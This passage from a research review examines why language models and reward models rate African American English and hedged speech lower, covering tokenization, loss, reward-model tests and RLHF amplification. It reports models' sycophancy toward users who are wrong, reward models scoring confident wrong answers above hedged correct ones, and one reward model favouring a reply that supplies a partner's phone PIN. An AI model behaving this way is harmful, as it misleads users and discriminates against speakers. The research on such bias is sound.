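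American forms also dominated all six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei checked. So a skew in the original text can persist through every later stage, and later data can make it somewhat stronger. AAE is probably no better represented than British English, since British English has its own schools, newspapers and publishers. But that's a guess, and running Deas and colleagues' method on the same 21 datasets could settle it fairly easily.

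### *The Dialect Tax*

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) is the fullest attempt to follow the chain further. It compares how models handle matched texts at each stage from reading to answering. Most of the tests use a revised version of ReDial, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues. ReDial has 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, which AAE speakers rewrote in their own dialect without changing the meaning or the correct answer.

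Yang began with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the tokens a model reads. A tokenizer may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three tokens. Across all the tokenizers Yang tested, AAE tweets needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard English versions. Indian and Singaporean English needed slightly fewer than standard English, though Yang's examples of those dialects came from software that applies grammatical rules, not from speakers.

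To test whether poor word splitting causes the accuracy gap between the dialects, Yang gave nine models the problems one character at a time. The gap should have shrunk if splitting were the cause, but it grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant change overall. Splitting words at the time of use is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Splitting could still have done harm during training, because all nine models were trained on ordinary tokens.

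The next test measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and $p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigned to token $w_t$ given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, so the two measures rank texts the same way.

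All nine base models had a higher loss on the AAE problems. The gap averaged about 0.56 nats and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the models. Since $e^{-0.56}$ is about 0.57, a model typically gave the next token in the AAE version only 57% as much probability as in the standard English version. Lin and colleagues had found gaps of a similar size in older models such as Llama 3.1 70B, which had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the standard English problems and 17.5 on the AAE ones.

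Yang then looked at gradients. The gradient of a text is the change to a model's parameters that would reduce its loss on that text, so it shows what the model would learn from reading it. One might expect two versions of the same problem to teach a model nearly the same thing. Yang measured how similar the gradients were (1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated) and compared each result with the similarity between *different* problems in standard English:

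$$z = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sigma^{-}}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average similarity between the two versions of a problem, $\mu^{-}$ is the average between unrelated standard English problems, and $\sigma^{-}$ is the standard deviation among the unrelated ones. A positive $z$ means that shared content makes the gradients more alike. For AAE it was negative. Yang repeated the measurement after damaging the standard English text in various ways:

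| Version compared with the standard English original | Average similarity | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated standard English problem | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 | −1.06 |
| 5% of characters inserted | 0.47 | −1.40 |
| 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 | −2.58 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 | −2.64 |
| Random capitals | 0.34 | −2.88 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.29 | −3.36 |

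African American English (AAE) changed the gradient about as much as deleting every seventh character did. Yang interprets this as a sign that AAE is harder for models to learn from.

The result may have a simpler cause, though. A model learning to predict AAE spellings and verb forms has to change different parameters from one learning standard ones, whatever the content. Alternating capitals had an even larger effect, and that is weak evidence about prejudice or understanding. The unrelated problems also come from the same benchmark and may share stock phrases, which would raise the baseline.

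The accuracy results are harder to explain away. AAE versions of the problems lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while typing noise and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yang also found a gap in every family of newer models tested, including GPT-5.5.

The same experiments raise a problem for the middle step of this explanation, that poorer internal representations cause worse results. Yang compared the models' representations of each altered text with their representations of the original. At the last layer, AAE was closer to the original than nearly all the noisy and translated versions were, yet it led to the largest loss of accuracy. If a poorer representation does cause the worse results, this measure of similarity doesn't capture the difference in quality. Another test showed that the models' internal states contain information about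 the dialect itself. Using only those states, a simple classifier correctly identified whether a problem was in AAE more than 99% of the time. Any prejudice about AAE speakers would depend on some signal of this kind.

Yang also tested ten reward models, each of which scored the correct answer to every problem twice, once after the standard English question and once after the AAE question. On programming problems, the scores were 0.43 points higher on average after the standard English question. On logic and planning they were slightly higher after the AAE question (by 0.08 and 0.14), and on mathematics there was no significant difference. All of these effects were small relative to the spread of the scores. Yang also had the reward models score single tokens, with no other context, as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in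 dialect text, such as "wanna", scored higher than tokens found only in standard English, such as "Calculate". A general penalty for unfamiliar text would not produce this pattern, but it's not obvious what a preference for "wanna" over "Calculate" means as an answer to that question.

Yang trained no models, so the study cannot show whether scarce data caused the gaps or when in training they arose. It found that models predict AAE worse and solve fewer problems written in it, but it did not measure whether they rate AAE speakers as less credible.

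### Do models mark down text they predict badly?

The last step in the argument is that poor prediction leads to a low rating. The best evidence for this comes from research on using models to judge other models' answers, where developers worry that a judge will favour its own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 strongly favoured its own answers: it agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favoured text that was familiar to them. They could not obtain perplexities, which measure how unexpected a text is to a model, from GPT-4, so they tested six open models instead. Most favoured the answer with the lower perplexity,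 and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Later tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave similar results.

Predictable answers may also be better, so a model that favours them only as much as people do might just be responding to quality. The models favoured predictable answers more than people did, which must be true if the missing-speech account is right.

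More recent work suggests that predictability explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether self-preference disappears among the answers that a judge finds most predictable. Self-preference was measured with a ratio that equals 1 when there is none. On a coding benchmark, the ratio was still 1.48 in the most predictable quarter of answers. On a health benchmark, it was only 1.03.

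Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied judges that had to choose between an answer in English and one in another language. Most judges favoured English. Part of this may be the same preference for predictable text, since models have read far more English than Swahili. But in the judge that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, the difference in perplexity had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. When an English answer competed with a Chinese one, the judge favoured English more than the difference in perplexity would predict.

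These studies compare chatbots' answers or whole languages. The same method would work for dialect. An auditor could take many matched pairs and fit a line:

$$r_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_i$$

For pair $i$, $r_i$ is the rating gap and $d_i$ is the difference in the model's loss on the two texts. The slope $\beta_1$ measures how much a rating falls as a text becomes harder to predict. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the gap that would remain if the model predicted both texts equally well. If poor prediction explains the whole gap, $\beta_0$ should be close to zero. Nobody seems to have published such a test for credibility ratings, although it would need only an open model and a set of alibis like King's.

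### Unfamiliar ways of reasoning

The same argument applies to how people reason, but the evidence is even weaker. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that GPT models' answers to tests of values and thinking style resembled those of people in Western, educated societies more than those of people elsewhere. This makes it plausible that a model would rate other ways of reasoning as less convincing. But the study did not test how models rate arguments, and a person who reasons in one style can still recognize a good argument in another.

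Research on autistic people's language is a little more relevant. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models with seven to nine billion parameters could identify ableism towards autistic people in 2,121 sentences from Reddit. The models often relied on single words. They tended to flag "aspie" and "autie", even when autistic people used these words for themselves, and they missed sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness. Giving them dozens of examples with human labels didn't fix this. They also struggled with figurative language. One sentence compared talking to non-autistic people to playing chess "with a color I cannot see", and DeepSeek's explanation was that the sentence normalized autism by comparing it to invisibility.

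These mistakes could come from a shortage of autistic people's writing in the training data, or from training text in which doctors and parents call autism a deficit and autistic people seldom respond. The models are also small by current standards. Misreading a sentence as ableist is different from judging its author unreliable, although a model that misread the chess metaphor in a witness statement might well rate the witness as confused.

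Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, told models to rewrite sentences as an autistic person would phrase them to other autistic people, and then as a non-autistic person would phrase them to other non-autistic people. The "autistic" versions kept slightly less of the original wording, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, but preserved the meaning about equally well. Some of the difference may come from models that failed to do the task. Mistral NeMo, for example, often wrote only "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version. The result is weak evidence that models represent autistic speech poorly, and we can't infer from it how they would rate an autistic speaker.

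Almost all the rating evidence for reasoning style comes from Kharchenko and colleagues' result on hedging. But hedging is very common in written English, so it is a poor example of speech that the training data lack.

### The rival reading: the data contain prejudice

On the other view, the training data cause the distortion through what people have written about a group, or in its name, rather than through how little of the group's own speech they contain. Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that such bias is unavoidable in the current design. A base model learns to match probabilities that reflect everything in the writers' heads, including their stereotypes.

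Resnik's example is the word "nurse". Nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. They often wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is a harmless clue. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, because most of them are women, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three facts produce the same kind of pattern in text, so training on word prediction doesn't teach the model to treat the third differently from the first.

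The same reasoning would apply to "had went" if writers mostly give it to characters they despise, and more data of that kind would only strengthen the connection a model learns. Resnik offers an argument, not an experiment, and doesn't show how strong the connection is for any particular dialect. Deas and colleagues' audit gives some support, since the annotators judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes. But their agreement on this question was no better than chance, so the figure means little by itself.

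### Missing speech or learned prejudice?

The two readings make different predictions once rarity and stigma come apart:

| Speech style | If speech is missing | If the data contain prejudice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but prestigious dialect | Lower ratings | Normal or high ratings | Models predict British English slightly worse than American, but nobody rated its speakers |
| Common but stigmatised dialect | Little or no gap | Lower ratings | No clean case, but models that predict AAE better stereotype it more |
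| Standard English with random typing errors | As large a gap as for an equally unpredictable dialect | A smaller gap, mostly about carelessness | Dialect usually does worse than errors |

British English is the closest example of a rare but prestigious dialect in these studies. Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in one British or American form. All ten models had a higher loss on the British version. In each of the five model families tested, the gap was larger after fine-tuning or feedback tuning than in the base model. Yet in Fleisig and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 kept most of the British features in its replies and almost none of the African American English ones. This fits the prejudice explanation, but British English isn't really rare, since it accounts for about a quarter of the spelling variants in C4. A better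 test would use a high-status dialect that people rarely write down.

Dialects that are common in text but stigmatised are also hard to find, because stigma keeps people from writing in them. Comparing models of different sizes can partly make up for this lack. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models predicted AAE better but showed stronger stereotypes. If poor prediction caused the stereotypes, they should have weakened. The result fits Resnik's account, in which a larger model copies human text more closely and so picks up more of its prejudices.

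In studies by Hofmann and colleagues and Bui and colleagues, the controls for random errors mostly suggest that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the distortion. Accuracy tests seem at first to suggest the same. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to standard English problems until the text was as hard to predict as the African American English (AAE) version. The two larger models they tested still did worse on AAE, but the smallest did not.

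But getting a sum wrong is not a sign of prejudice, and the mistakes suggest a version of the missing-speech account in which the model hasn't learned what AAE forms mean. When an AAE prompt included "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, GPT-4o did not interpret this as an instruction to use that name. Typing errors are common on the web, and a reader who has seen enough of them can usually recover the intended word. AAE grammar carries meanings that a model has to learn, so a text in AAE can be harder to understand than a misspelled one even when it is no more surprising, which is why the error controls don't count against this explanation.

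A researcher could test for misunderstanding directly by asking the model when the man in the alibi woke up and where he went next. If the model answers correctly but still rates him as less believable than a man who gives the same alibi in standard English, it has not misunderstood him. Lin and colleagues had models rephrase AAE problems in standard English before solving them. Accuracy improved but stayed below accuracy on the original standard English problems, and the models may have made their mistakes while rephrasing.

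Two other findings are hard to explain by a lack of any kind of speech in the training data. Hofmann and colleagues' results matched the stereotypes of 1933, whereas a model that merely failed to interpret a speaker's words might give vague or erratic answers. In Bui and colleagues' study, naming a German dialect usually produced more bias than the dialect itself, although a label gives the model nothing unfamiliar to read.

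In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated people who wrote tweets in AAE or standard English, seeing the tweets either separately or together. The bias was greater when the tweets were shown together. An AAE tweet is easier to predict after a standard English version of it, so unfamiliarity with AAE should matter less in that setting. But the paired design may itself have enlarged the difference, as in Bui and colleagues' study.

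The evidence points fairly clearly to prejudice in the training data as the cause of biased judgments of character. A lack of AAE speech in the data better explains failures of understanding, which could lower a rating of competence or make an honest account seem muddled. The two causes can also combine, because if everyday AAE is scarce, lyrics, imitations and stereotypes make up more of what a model learns about AAE speakers. In that case, adding more AAE from the same sources would do little good, but adding transcripts of everyday conversation should help. Experiments that change the training data can test this.

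## The view that human raters' norms cause the distortion

A third explanation is that the distortion arises later in training, from the choices of the people who compare a model's answers. Checking whether an answer is right takes time, so raters may pick the one that sounds more credible, which usually means fluent, confident and in standard English. Feedback tuning would then push the model towards those qualities. If the model applied the same standard to other people's words, it would give lower ratings to a witness who hedges or an applicant who writes in AAE. This could happen even if the training text contained plenty of such speech and no hostility towards it.

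Human raters seem to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and tuning can greatly amplify a small bias of this kind. The evidence that they also give lower scores to African American English (AAE) is mixed. Hardly anyone has directly tested the last step of the argument, that how a model writes affects how it rates people.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally accurate answers, one confident and one hedged, and pick the confident one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices must score the confident answer higher by the logarithm of the odds:

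$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

Reinforcement learning does not simply maximise this reward. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because an unrestrained model tends to find odd text that happens to score well. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of tuning is:

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{0}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

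Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives the answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\pi^{*}(y)$ is its probability after tuning. Dividing the expression for the confident answer by the one for the hedged answer shows that tuning multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, which equals $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers, starting from 50% | Confident answers, starting from 10% |
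|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 87% |

At β = 1, a model that starts from even odds ends up hedging 40% of the time, which is how often the raters chose the hedged answer. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it hedges only 2% of the time.

A 60% preference for confident answers can arise even if most raters don't care about style. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it encouraged raters to mark ties and then dropped the ties before training the reward model. If 50 of 100 comparisons were ties, 30 favoured the confident answer and 20 favoured the hedged one, the reward model would learn from a 60% preference.

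Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove general results about this kind of growth. (Their β is the inverse of the one above, so a larger value means stronger tuning.) They show that under light tuning the direction of change depends on the average log-odds across pairs, rather than on how often raters prefer one type of answer, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters choose the confident answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but in the tenth the confident answer is a dangerous bluff and they choose the hedged one 99% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing the confident answer is then 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.1, so light tuning would make the model hedge more.

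The researchers tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. They then used "best-of-N" selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others.

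Best-of-N sampling can exaggerate a small reward for confidence even more than tuning does. If half the candidate answers were confident and only confidence raised an answer's score, picking the highest-scoring of four would give a confident answer 94% of the time, however small the difference in reward.

The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the experiments concern agreement rather than confidence or dialect. But the mathematics applies to any feature that raters favour, as long as the starting model sometimes produces it and sometimes doesn't.

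### Do raters reward confidence or punish doubt?

The first studies of this question date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are long out of date. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write answers normally, assertively or cautiously, using instructions the raters could not see. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another scored their overall quality. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

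The crowdworkers generally missed some factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. Tone also led them to report more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the normal ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because those were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may reward an assertive tone, or good answers may tend to sound assertive. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model sounds and its internal certainty, so an assertive tone may be a poor clue to accuracy.

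Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", in the chosen and rejected answers of four public preference datasets. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in the rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore penalized doubt without rewarding emphatic confidence, and they preferred plain statements to both.

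Other people seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 Americans the opening words of an AI system's answers and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The players relied on answers with plain openings about 90% of the time, the same rate as for openings that expressed certainty. They looked up about 90% of the answers that began by expressing doubt.

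The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalized weakeners much more than the raters did. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 5.89-point gap between plain openings and weakeners means choosing the plain opening 99.7% of the time, whereas raters in the datasets chose answers with weakeners only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough, because the reward model scored only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. Even so, either the model's scores greatly exaggerated the raters' dislike of doubt or the penalty came from somewhere else.

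The best recent test comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to questions of general knowledge and mathematics, stating each answer either directly or after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Since hedging can deserve a lower score, Fein and colleagues defined the order that a fair reward model should produce:

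$$r(\text{correct, direct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they were hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often scored a direct wrong answer higher. One of the five was the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used, but another was at the top of a leading benchmark for reward models.

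Developers can correct a known preference, as they have done with length. Fein and colleagues found that the oldest of five reward models favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, penalised them. All five still penalised hedging.

None of this proves that raters hold a norm of treating people who hedge as less credible. If a chatbot hedges when asked for the capital of Palau, the user still has to look it up. Raters may mark the answer down for that reason, without thinking less of whoever wrote it. By contrast, a witness's "I think" is useful because we usually want to know how sure a witness is.

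### Who the raters are

If raters' norms affect how models judge credibility, it matters who the raters are. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of models from five companies. The most detailed account, which is also one of the oldest, is for InstructGPT. It had 40 contractors, of whom 53% were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a university degree.

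OpenAI chose these contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, and it counted agreement below 75% against an applicant. Coyne cites the project as a clear case of raters extending the designers' judgment, since the InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Any credibility norm that InstructGPT picked up therefore came from the researchers as well as the contractors.

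For an early assistant in 2022, Anthropic hired crowdworkers in the United States without screening them for agreement. About 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic looked for strong writers, hoping they would also be better judges, and observed an agreement rate of 63%. Choosing raters for their writing seems likely to favour people who value polished standard English, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

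Chalkidis found almost nothing about who the raters were for later models. In its documents on Gemini, Google mentions diversity of age, gender and ethnicity for "certain" data projects but does not say whether these include preference data. OpenAI disclosed no further details from GPT-4 onwards.

Some recent public datasets draw on more varied raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents one with 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. But the researchers told the raters to follow their own opinions rather than a set of rules, which left them free to apply whatever credibility norms they had.

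Raters may not have firm opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of research showing that people readily answer questions they have no view on, forming preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A rater with no view of which answer is better has little to judge by except how the answers sound.

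*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding which cues raters use. It breaks answers down into simple features and tests which of them predict raters' choices, so researchers don't have to guess the features in advance. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that between five and ten features accounted for much of the pattern in six datasets. One such feature is an answer in several paragraphs with headers. The same method could test whether standard English also predicts raters' choices.

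### How reward models score AAE

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American English (AAE). They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into AAE, applying first ten grammar rules and then ten rules that respell words to match AAE pronunciation. AAE speakers had earlier rated the respelling software's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

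The researchers also had 2,365 pairs of texts in which people, not software, had written both versions. Most were tweets, with no prompt and no better or worse answer, so the researchers could use them in only one of the tests.

| Test | Source of the AAE text | Result for the 17 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two answers | Software | All less accurate in AAE, by 4 points on average (12 significantly) |
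| Score the same text in both dialects | Software | All scored standard English higher |
| Score the same text in both dialects | People | 6 scored standard English higher, 9 scored AAE higher, 2 showed no clear difference |
| Score answers to a question in AAE | Software | All scored answers in standard English higher |

The loss of accuracy could have serious effects. One reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone was in standard English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

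But the lower accuracy looks more like a failure to understand AAE than a result of raters simply disliking it. A fixed penalty for AAE would lower the scores of both answers equally and leave their order unchanged. A failure to understand AAE fits the view that it is missing from the data. Mire and colleagues also suggest this explanation, having found that AAE is scarce in the preference datasets used to train reward models.

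The scores for single texts are closer to what the view about raters predicts. With the software's translations, the gap in favour of standard English was large, ranging from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. With the human-written texts, it ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of AAE. When the researchers instead measured resemblance to AAE on a continuous scale, nine of the 17 models gave human-written texts lower scores as the resemblance grew, and eight gave them higher ones.

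The obvious explanation for the difference is that the software's AAE is awkward and reward models penalise awkward text. But the scores for the human-written texts are also hard to interpret, because reward models usually score an assistant's answers and these texts were mostly tweets paired with an empty prompt. The reward models in Yang's *The Dialect Tax* were given AAE questions written by people, and they also favoured standard English on some tasks but not on others. The evidence for a large and consistent penalty therefore comes from text that no AAE speaker wrote.

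The human-written set includes what appear to be the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The language models in that study linked the AAE versions with bad traits, yet more than half of the reward models gave those versions the higher score. The two studies tested different models, but the results suggest that a model can give a text a high score and still associate its writer with bad traits.

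In the last test, the reward models favoured answers in standard English even when the question was in AAE, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. The awkward translations may again account for part of this preference. It could also come from a norm about how chatbots should talk, which AAE speakers may share. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Those ratings of chatbots don't show that AAE speakers distrust each other.

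Nobody asked the raters to judge the AAE versions, so we can't confidently blame them for the distortion. A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on, so even a real penalty for AAE might predate the raters' choices.

### Whose preferences reward models share

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reward models with the preferences of different groups of people. It used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world talked to chatbots, scored the answers and described themselves. The groups differed in what they said they wanted. Black and African participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation.

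For every pair of answers, the researchers checked whether the reward model favoured the same one as the person who had asked the question. They then calculated how often it agreed with each group. For each attribute, the gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement:

| Attribute | Gap in percentage points, lowest to highest among the nine models | Models with a significant difference |
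|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |

(The other two attributes were employment and marital status.)

The gap for religion is probably inflated, because the extremes lie further apart by chance when there are many small groups. Participants also asked their own questions. If one group tended to ask questions with a clearly better answer, a reward model would agree with that group more often even if it fit the group's preferences no better. The consistent differences by ethnicity and location still suggest that reward models fit some people's preferences better than others', as we would expect if the raters came mostly from a few places.

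Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, and compared the average rewards. Answers given as an American averaged −5.30, and those given as someone from Latin America or the Caribbean averaged −6.10. The average was −5.47 for answers given as a White person, −5.79 as a Black or African person, and −6.33 as an Indigenous person. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference as large as that between the White and Black averages means the higher-scoring answer would be chosen about 58% of the time, close to the invented figure of 60% above.

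However, the answers differed in content, so they are not matched pairs. They also reflect how GPT-4o portrays each group's thinking, which may be a stereotype.

The researchers' explanation is that people in richer regions supply more feedback because they use chatbots more, and that many paid raters live in Asia. But they had no data on who rated the answers for these reward models, and their results fit the explanation poorly. By average score, answers in the role of someone from Asia ranked third of the ten locations, and those in the role of an ethnically Asian person ranked fourth of six.

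### From writing to rating

Even if raters favour confident standard English, a model that learns to avoid hedges in its own answers will not necessarily distrust people who hedge. A lawyer who writes formal letters, for example, may still trust clients who send informal ones. For raters' norms to cause the distortion, some mechanism must extend them from the model's own writing to its judgments of speakers.

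Tuning how a model writes may also change how it rates speakers, because it uses the same parameters for both. Tuning makes plain, assured text more predictable to the model, and Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges often favour text that is more predictable to them. Together, these effects would give assured speakers higher ratings as a side effect of tuning. There is some evidence for each effect, but nobody seems to have tested whether they combine to change ratings of people.

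Models tuned with DPO offer a more exact link. For such a model, the following ratio acts as a hidden reward score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, so the score measures how much tuning raised the probability of the answer. Mire and colleagues scored texts this way using three models with "DPO" in their names. On the standard English prompts, the better answer got the higher score 71% to 75% of the time, so a model trained to write text can also be used to rate it.

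The researchers had to calculate this score from the probabilities of two models, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same scale when someone asks it to rate a job applicant out of five. On the human-written pairs, the three DPO models gave the AAE version the higher score, so tuning had not made them favour standard English in those texts.

Models mark down hedging in text they did not write. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the models it tested as judges were biased against expressions of certainty or doubt in other models' answers, and more strongly against doubt. All seven models in the simulated interviews by Kharchenko and colleagues gave hedged answers lower marks. These results match the standard that raters apply to chatbots. But neither study tested the models' base versions, which might also mark down hedging, since the web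 has a lot of advice to sound confident in interviews.

Hedging affected larger judge models less, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes about African American English in larger models. This suggests that the two biases have different causes. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and found that human feedback made no detectable difference to dialect prejudice, which is evidence against raters playing a large role in it.

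If a reward model itself rates speakers, its biases affect the ratings without first passing to another model. Fein and colleagues note that developers already use reward models to select answers and filter training data. An employer who scored applicants' answers with one of the five models in their study would probably penalise hedging heavily. It isn't clear that anyone does this, since prompting an ordinary chatbot is easier. The more likely danger is indirect, because a model that penalises hedging can replace human raters and so supply the feedback for the next model. Fein and colleagues did not examine how far a model absorbs a reward model's biases during tuning.

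Raters' norms would most directly affect how a model judges speakers through prompts that ask for an opinion of a person, but developers have not published how many of these prompts they use. The little evidence available suggests that raters push models to judge people generously. Chalkidis notes that the InstructGPT raters had to flag any answer that denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgment, which would discourage harsh opinions of people.

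*Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024) reports a result that fits this view. The researchers asked models to predict how conversations between people would end. GPT-4 underestimated the probability of a bad outcome, such as a personal attack or a refusal to give to charity, by about 11%, and a tuned version of Llama 2 did so by about 6%. The researchers suspected that raters dislike gloomy predictions, though they had no untuned version of GPT-4 for comparison. If they are right, feedback tuning can change how a model judges people, although in this case it made the judgments more favorable.

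## The view that learned fairness norms cause the distortion

On a fourth view, the distortion comes from a fairness norm that models learn in tuning. Developers don't want models to judge people by race, gender or other protected traits. A model can comply by ignoring the trait and weighing what the person says, or by ignoring both. Training that discourages harsh opinions of people could also discourage any assessment of them. On this view, some models discard the reports of people with protected traits, who would lose credibility even if the training data held plenty of their speech and no prejudice against them.

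Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, provide the main evidence for this view. They asked recent models how far to trust another participant's report, which none of the dialect studies did. However, they varied only the description of the speaker, not the speech style.

### The two-urn game

In the game, a red urn holds mostly red chips and a blue urn holds the same share of blue ones. The prompt gives the model that share, the probability that the red urn is in play, and the colour of one chip from the urn in play. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip, which the model can't check. The report is always hedged in the same way: "My chip this round came up red, for what it's worth", followed by a doubt about how informative the report is. The model rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1,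 justifies the rating in two or three sentences, and gives its final belief about which urn is in play. Reports are true 80% of the time, but the prompt leaves this out.

There were 22 descriptions of the participant. One was "another participant", and four added an irrelevant trait such as being left-handed. Nine used a single word for race, ethnicity or nationality. The other eight combined race (Black or white), gender (male or female) and role (professor or elementary-school pupil).

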